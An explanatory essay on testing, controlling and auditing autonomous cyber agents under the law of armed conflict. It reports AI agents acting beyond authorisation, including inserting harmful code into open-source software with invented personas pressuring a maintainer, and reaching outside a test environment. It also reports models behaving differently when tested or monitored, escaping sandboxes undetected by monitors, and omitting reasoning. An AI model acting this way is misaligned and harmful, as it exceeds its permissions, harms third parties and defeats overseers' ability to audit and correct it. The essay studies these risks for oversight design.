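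The closest thing to a test on cyber targets happened by accident. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The worst incident involved a piece of open-source software. One agent tried to slip harmful code into it, and made up online personas to press the maintainer to approve the change (AISI, quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

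The incident bears directly on distinction, even though there was no war and nobody had told the agents to respect the law of armed conflict, because an agent that leaves its assigned targets can make a commander's careful choice of target worthless. It happened in only a few runs, which makes it the kind of failure a short review would miss.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

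An armed force could test agents more safely on a closed copy of a realistic network. It might put hospital records and army software on the same physical computer, give some servers misleading names, and leave an expired emblem on a clinic's system. The testers would then score the agent on what it damaged, not on how well it explained itself. They would still have to monitor the test network's boundary. In one cyber test described by AISI, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test's infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

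### When an agent notices the test

Tests predict an agent's behaviour in war only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A test network may contain invented company names, no real users and a suspiciously convenient flaw, and a model trained on text about AI testing may recognise these signs. It might then spare a hospital in the test but not in war. This can happen without planned deception. If developers mostly rewarded the model for restraint in situations that looked like tests, it may have learned restraint only for those situations.

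Mistaking a real network for an exercise is at least as dangerous in war as the opposite mistake, because the agent may see no reason to spare anything in the network. The operators of GTG-1002 exploited a similar confusion when they told Claude that it was testing defences.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), one finding is that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

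Test awareness also weakens the statistics. If the agent that left all 1,000 civilian machines alone recognised 900 of those cases as tests and was careful for that reason, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The highest error rate consistent with the results is then about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent, or roughly 290 wrongful attacks among 9,800 civilian machines. The testers may also not know which 100 cases to count.

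Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it suspects a test. But AISI found that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to, so a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one. Building tests from records of real networks should help more, because it removes some of the clues that a scenario is a test.

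Monitoring the agent during use could catch what the tests missed, but monitoring is also becoming less reliable. AISI told models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos figure comes from a pre-release version without its usual safeguards and leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

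AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before use, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Test awareness mainly affects auditing, so weapons reviewers should not rely on observed behaviour alone. They should also check which operational constraints would still work if the agent behaved worse than in the tests. For example, a firewall around the target network blocks an agent whether or not it treats the situation as a test.

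### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues propose a number that reviewers could use to decide whether a state has enough control over an agent. They give the agent between 0 and 1 on five dimensions: how well the state understands it (*U*), can predict its actions (*P*), can override them (*O*), has time to intervene (*T*) and can audit them afterwards (*A*). Overriding carries the most weight:

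score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The agent passes if its score reaches a threshold that depends on the target:

threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*)

Here π is the probability that the target is civilian. If there are several possible targets, it refers to the one most likely to be civilian. *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The formula gives the score of an imaginary borderline agent that gets 1 − 1/*R* for overriding and π for each of the other four dimensions. With *R* = 15 and π = 0.85, the threshold is:

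(0.7 × 0.85) + 0.3 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875

Nayak and colleagues say that they chose the weights and *R* for illustration, and that no court has adopted *R* = 15. But any other value would have the same problem, because the law sets no ratio and provides no unit for measuring one. The formula also turns *R* into a required ability to override the agent, but a commander who can stop an agent at any moment may still have ordered an attack that will cause excessive harm.

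The treatment of distinction is harder to accept. Nayak and colleagues describe an imaginary defensive agent that has good safeguards and scores 0.91. The table shows when this agent would pass if *R* is 15.

| Probability that the target is civilian | Threshold | Does an agent with a score of 0.91 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.63 | Yes |
| 85% | 0.875 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.91 | Yes, just |
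| 100% | 0.98 | No |

The formula wrongly lets better control make up for weaker evidence about the target. No reasonable commander could attack a target that is 90 percent likely to be civilian, however good the controls. Yet a perfectly controlled agent would score 1.0 and pass even if its target were certainly a hospital. Nayak and colleagues say that passing does not prove compliance, and that the agent should also meet the minimum on each dimension separately, but the attack on the hospital would meet all of those minimums too.

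Nayak and colleagues also score eleven real operations, all below 0.875, from 0.19 for Industroyer2, malware aimed at Ukraine's power grid in 2022, to 0.66 for Volt Typhoon. They leave out the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds intrusion because people directed those operations. But it is doubtful that all eleven involved autonomous weapons under the paper's definition, which requires a system that selects its own targets and actions without a person approving each engagement.

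Volt Typhoon should probably have been left out for the same reason. This Chinese state-sponsored hacking group kept access to parts of US critical infrastructure for at least five years. Microsoft's 2023 description of the group emphasised hands-on work by human operators using tools already in the victims' networks. Nayak and colleagues argue that nobody reviews a set of targets continuously for five years, which may be true but does not show that software chose the targets. The group was also preparing for possible later sabotage, and most states would not call such preparation an attack.

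Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2017 ransomware worm WannaCry fit the definition better because they spread from machine to machine without approval. But they followed fixed instructions, so their scores are weak evidence about agents that learn.

The scoring method also favours the conclusion that every operation lacked control. Nayak and colleagues give a dimension the lowest value if public reports do not mention it. They describe this as a bias against their finding, although their finding is that all the scores are low. A secret operation with excellent controls could fail only because nobody outside it knew about them.

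As a check, three copies of a language model scored the same cases independently. Their scores agreed closely, though copies of one model may share the same errors. They rated the real operations even lower, none above 0.37, and gave the imaginary defensive agent only 0.80 to 0.82. That is below the threshold, so the paper's one example of an agent that passes failed this check. Nayak and colleagues report this and call the example their weakest claim.

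A formula with these problems could do damage if states wrote it into law. Nayak and colleagues propose treaty text that would make a state responsible for harm from actions within the limits it had set for the agent. The state could escape responsibility by showing that the agent had passed the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside those limits. Under existing law, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders, so the proposal would excuse a state in some cases where it is now responsible.

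The five dimensions are more useful as separate questions in a weapons review. An army's lawyers could refuse to approve any agent that its operators cannot stop in time, even if it scores highly on record-keeping. They would still have to establish separately that the targets are military.

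## Showing afterwards what an agent did

An agent that passed its weapons review may still disable the wrong server. Its commander then has to decide whether to use it again, and a court may have to decide whether anyone committed a crime. The enemy has to decide whether this was an accident or a deliberate violation. All three need to know what the operators expected, which they can't learn from the damage alone.

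### Why the damage is not enough

Whether an attack was lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, so neither a disabled clinic nor the absence of harm is enough to show whether the attacker broke the law.

Suppose careful units carry out 950 of every 1,000 attacks and disable a clinic in 2 percent of them. Careless units carry out the other 50 and disable a clinic in 20 percent. Careful units would then disable 19 clinics and careless ones 10. An observer who blamed carelessness for every disabled clinic would be wrong about two times out of three. The other 40 careless attacks would leave no disabled clinic to investigate.

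Suppose state A's agent disables an army logistics server in state B, and a clinic on the same host loses its patient records. Investigators would need at least the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Orders | Which goal and targets a person approved |
| Limits | Which machines, tools and times were off limits |
| Information available at the time | What A's officers knew about the clinic before launch, and what the agent found later |
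| Each action | What the agent did to each machine, and when |
| Each abort | When the agent stopped, why, and whether anyone followed it up |
| Harm found later | What happened to the clinic, and whether A corrected its forecasts before the next attack |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats a sequence of actions, rather than a single action, as the unit of harm. A log should therefore preserve, in order, what the agent retrieved, which rules the software checked, whom it consulted and where the command ran. The order matters because A's position is much worse if its agent read a file naming the clinic before wiping the host than if the agent found the file afterwards.

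Information from before the attack is the easiest part to fake, since an officer could write a careful forecast the next morning and backdate it. The system described in *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a trusted timestamp to its record of an agent's run. If A's planners timestamped their forecasts in the same way, they could show that a forecast existed before the clinic lost its records, but not that anybody had read it.

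### How much a person decided

Orders are hardest to judge when they leave a lot to the agent. Saito and colleagues divide goal-specification granularity, or how much a person fixes at launch, into five levels.

| Level | What the person fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully specified | Target, method and steps | Run this exploit against host H at 02:00 to stop its fuel-control program |
| 2. Method-specified | Target and type of method | Stop the program on host H by exploiting its file-sharing service |
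| 3. Target-specified | Target | Stop host H from controlling fuel distribution |
| 4. Scope-specified | Area or class of targets | Disrupt fuel distribution at this base |
| 5. Goal-specified | Objective only | Disrupt the enemy army's fuel supply |

The level of detail describes the person's instruction, not the agent, so the same agent can run at any level. Approvals that a person gives during the operation belong in a separate record. Goals that an agent sets for its subagents do not raise the level, because no person chose them.

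A detailed order can still be unlawful, as an order to wipe a named hospital server would be. The level shows what anyone could have assessed before launch. At Level 3, an officer can verify host H and estimate the harm from losing it. At Level 5, nobody could have done this for targets the agent had not yet chosen, so a court would want to see what other limits the commander set.

The boundaries between levels are sometimes unclear. Saito and colleagues put the hacktivist who sends agents into a logistics company's network at Level 5, although naming one company's network looks more like Level 4. Investigators should therefore keep the original instruction as well as the level number.

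Existing tools leave this information out because they serve other purposes. Capability tests measure whether an agent completes a task, watermarks help show that a model produced a text, and access controls track who used how much computing power. Saito and colleagues propose that cloud platforms assign each launch a level and record it in the audit log with the model and the customer.

They accept that this would miss hacktivists who run agents on their own computers. Platforms also have little commercial reason to collect evidence that might expose them to liability. And an operator could split a vague goal into several precise-looking requests, much as the GTG-1002 attackers did with Claude. Most of these obstacles do not apply to an armed force, which can order its own units to keep a record of every instruction.

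### Logs that reveal tampering

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. A digital signature shows whose key signed the log. An operator who holds the key could still rewrite the whole chain undetected, unless an outsider has a recent fingerprint to compare it with.

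These methods protect what is in the log but cannot reveal actions the agent never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

They recommend settling four things before anyone reads the records: the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how to judge from the evidence whether the agent followed the rule. A's army might claim, for example, that in March its agent attacked only machines on an approved list. One attack on a machine outside the list disproves this if the list is complete and the records show A's agent was responsible.

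Confirming the claim is much harder. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories that leave identical records. In A's case, the agent might have wiped a clinic's server and left this out of its log, or it might never have touched the server. Someone who reads only the log cannot tell which happened, so the claim remains undecidable. It is also undecidable if the log is lost. Losing a log is a failure of record-keeping, but it does not prove a violation.

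The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its operators can write to. A's army could send all the agent's commands through a relay run by a different unit, which would log them. But if the agent works by itself inside B's network, its actions don't pass through the relay. The only independent records are then B's, so A cannot prove compliance from its own records, however carefully it keeps them.

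Approvals need an independent record too. If the agent's own interface logs that an officer clicked "approve", this shows only that somebody using the officer's account clicked it. Zhao and colleagues want a separate server to record the approval and tie it to the exact action, which in A's case would include the target and the tool. Even that record would not show that the officer understood what they were approving.

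### Secure hardware and registered mission plans

Some processors can perform hardware attestation, which means calculating a fingerprint of the software they load and signing it with a key stored in the chip. An inspector who knows the fingerprint of the approved agent can check whether the same version ran on a particular machine. The inspector has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key. Attestation also does not show whether the agent's targets were military, or whether another copy was running elsewhere.

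In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It combines attestation with legal records. An armed force would first enter each AI system in an independent registry that links the system to the defence organisation responsible for it. A planner would then write a mission plan in the usual military format and pair its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. Each rule gives a condition, an action that it permits or forbids, and any notice required.

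When an officer approves the plan, the software seals it, records the officer's name and links the plan to the registered system. A component called the legal interlock then checks each action against the plan before the system takes it, and either allows it, blocks it or refers it to a commander. For the most serious actions, the plan can require approval from several officers' separate interlocks, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force.

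Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary rescue drone that loses its radio link in the mountains. A chip in the drone keeps blocking manoeuvres outside the plan, and the drone's authority lapses at the limits the plan sets. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of the chip's decisions. If a commander has cancelled the mission in the meantime, the drone receives the cancellation only then.

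The design suits drones better than cyber agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nothing equivalent to the chip binds a software agent once its operator moves it to an uncontrolled computer. An agent inside B's network runs on B's computers. A could instead keep the agent on its own attested machines and send only commands into B's network, but that requires a connection, which Stuxnet's makers could not count on.

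The interlock can enforce a list of permitted servers, but the commander and the legal adviser still have to judge distinction and proportionality. Blycha and colleagues say their security analysis must still address the risk that the interlock forges or suppresses the records it produces. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to measure how much harm the design prevents, but have not yet reported the results.

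| Tool | What it can prove | To whom | What a state could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the granularity level | How much a person fixed at launch | Commanders and courts that can read the original instruction | Unofficial or later instructions |
| Signed, hash-chained log | That nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received a fingerprint | Anyone who trusts that outsider | Actions the agent never logged |
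| Separate unit's log | Which commands passed through its relay | Anyone who trusts the unit | What the agent did by itself in the enemy's network |
| Hardware attestation | Which software ran on a particular machine | Anyone who trusts the chip and knows the approved version | Other machines and copies |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Who approved which limits, and what the interlock decided | Anyone who trusts the registry and the interlock | Unregistered agents and suppressed records |

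### Telling a legislature within 72 hours

Inside a state, courts and inspectors may be able to demand records and question the people who wrote them. In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed giving legislators a similar role. If a government authorised an autonomous cyber agent for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure, it would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information.

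The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who deployed the agent and who commanded the operation, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. Because officials could easily write an uninformative summary, the committee could question the reviewers in closed session. Malik and colleagues argue that false testimony is harder to keep consistent than a false document, but they know of no study that tests this for secret oversight. The committee would then publish its findings with the secrets removed.

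An agent can do a lot of damage in 72 hours, so the notice would help with later review more than it would prevent a bad attack. The proposal also excludes purely defensive tools. A government might use this exception for an agent that strikes back, unless the law defined "defensive" narrowly.

Most oversight bodies could not lawfully receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues examined six.

| Body | Obstacle |
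|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the operation is not part of an ongoing one |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
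| German parliamentary oversight panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to secret operational briefings |
| US congressional intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but military operations fall under different rules |

The committees with the best access to secrets are often the ones most clearly barred from looking at current operations. Malik and colleagues explain this as a political bargain, in which governments shared secrets on condition that legislators did not second-guess operations in progress. They prefer the Canadian approach, in which a minister must give reasons to block the review of an ongoing operation, and the block ends when the operation does. A legislature could add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start, even if the committee has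 to wait before examining it.

They say that at most one of the six bodies, the American one, could receive the notice today. But they are wrong that the US Congress learns of military cyber operations only through quarterly briefings. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires written notice to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers operations against countries or terrorist groups with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, if, for example, planners expect medium or high collateral effects. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours after the armed forces use an approved cyber weapon, even in open war. Neither section applies to covert action.

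The United States is therefore closer to the proposal than Malik and colleagues suggest. The main difference is that the American deadline starts after the operation or the use of the weapon, not when someone authorises it. If an agent runs for a month, Congress might not learn about it until the month is over. The two sections also do not require the notice to cover proportionality.

### What one state can show another

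B's government cannot summon A's officers, and has no reason to trust A's keys, chips or registry. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log that the operator controls may reveal tampering, but others must still trust the operator. A also has good reason to keep its logs secret, since they would reveal its exploits and the other networks it has entered.

A could give a neutral state a fingerprint of its log each day without revealing the contents. If B later accused A of deliberately attacking the clinic, A could disclose the relevant entries, and the neutral state could confirm that they existed before the dispute. If A used a type of log called a Merkle log, it could prove that a single entry belonged to the log without revealing the others. A would still choose which entries to show, and could have left incriminating ones out of the log from the start.

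B could produce its own server records, but it might have forged them. The evidence would be strongest if A's sealed log and B's records agreed on details and neither side had seen the other's copy, since enemies have little reason to coordinate their stories. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the July 2026 break-in by comparing records like this, but they were willing to talk to each other.

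An outside body could make the comparison for hostile states. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for an International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can investigate alleged serious violations if the states concerned accept its role. It may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to. Its first investigation came only in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol. The investigators established that the patrol's vehicle had hit an anti-tank mine. A server is harder to investigate because its owner usually wants to wipe and rebuild it quickly. B's technicians would have to copy the disks before that happened.

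States seem unlikely to create a stronger inspectorate for cyber operations soon. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) describes states as "coy" about their own operations. The UN's new permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, works by consensus and has no power to investigate incidents. It inherits 11 norms that states agreed in 2015, which Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* calls the "high-water mark" of the UN's cyber negotiations. The Mechanism's predecessor, the UN working group known as the OEWG, reaffirmed that the norms are voluntary and non-binding. Under one of them, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution.

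*The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that AI does not have a clear place in this framework and suggests that the Global Mechanism discuss it. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI*, published in September 2026, draws lessons from the cyber talks for future talks on military AI and highlights cooperation, accountability and confidence building. Confidence building is probably the most promising of these for now. States have already set up a UN directory of officials to contact after a cyber incident, but have no agreed way to check whether anyone complies with the norms.

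Even a perfect record would not settle every dispute, because states may disagree about the law. Only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to UNIDIR's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). One state's log might prove that its agent carried out no "attack" as that state defines the word, but the other state in the dispute might use a wider definition.

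### False alarms and mutual restraint

Enemies often hold back because each expects the other to do the same. Saito and colleagues see distinction partly as a shared limit that lets hostile parties coordinate on restraint. Legally, civilians keep their protection even if the enemy breaks the rules. But states can also refrain from attacks that might be lawful, such as disabling a power grid that an army shares with civilians, and this restraint can break down if one side thinks the other has abandoned it.

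Suppose A's agent encounters B's agent 20 times a month and has a 5 percent chance each time of mistaking something harmless for an attack. If these errors are independent, A's agent will raise at least one false alarm in about 64 percent of months.

Game theorists study such situations as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking alone but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The strategy "tit for tat", which holds back at first and then copies the other side's last move, won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. It works well when both sides see each other's moves correctly, but errors, called noise, undermine it.

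Suppose both agents play tit for tat, each makes the same 5 percent error, and neither ever misses a real attack. An agent then holds back only if the other agent held back last time and it read this correctly. The chance that it holds back is therefore multiplied by 0.95 at each encounter:

chance of holding back after *n* encounters = 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 36 percent after one month and about 5 percent after three, although neither side ever chose to attack first. Each false alarm leads to a real attack, which the other side answers. Neither agent ever mistakes an attack for restraint, so once both are attacking, the exchange doesn't end.

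Forgiveness means letting some alarms pass without an answer. If each side ignores a share *g* of all alarms, true or false, the share of encounters in which it holds back eventually settles at:

*g* / (*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*))

| Share of alarms that each side ignores | Long-run share of encounters in which it holds back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 33% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% |

The drawback is that some real attacks also go unanswered. In a standard version of the game, each side gets 3 points if both hold back, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0, so a single attack gains the attacker 2 points. If the victim answers two attacks out of three and the attacker then holds back again, the attacker has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points, an average loss of 2. If the victim ignored more than a third of attacks, a single attack would gain the attacker more than it lost on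 average. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same limit of one-third in their 1992 work on "generous" tit for tat.

Governments cannot measure their enemies' payoffs this precisely, and they should not ignore a serious attack because of a random draw. They could instead leave small, reversible incidents unanswered and require a person to examine the rest.

If officials consult before retaliating and discover nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of retaliating by mistake falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent per encounter, and the share of months with at least one mistaken retaliation falls from 64 to about 10 percent. Consultation alone only slows the collapse under tit for tat, because some errors remain. But if each side also ignores 10 percent of the remaining alarms, it holds back in about 96 percent of encounters, compared with 69 percent without consultation.

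Officials need time and evidence for this. They get time if an agent isolates the affected computers instead of striking back, and they can compare sealed logs as evidence. If B's agent did attack by mistake, B can also admit it and accept a limited response without retaliating, which Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod called "contrition" in a 1995 paper. Contrition does not help when A's alarm is false, because B has nothing to admit.

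In practice, errors also tend to come in groups. If a faulty software update causes 12 false alarms in one night, an agent that ignores a third of them will still retaliate eight times. When the number of alarms suddenly rises, armed forces should therefore suspend automatic responses until they have checked whether their own software is at fault.
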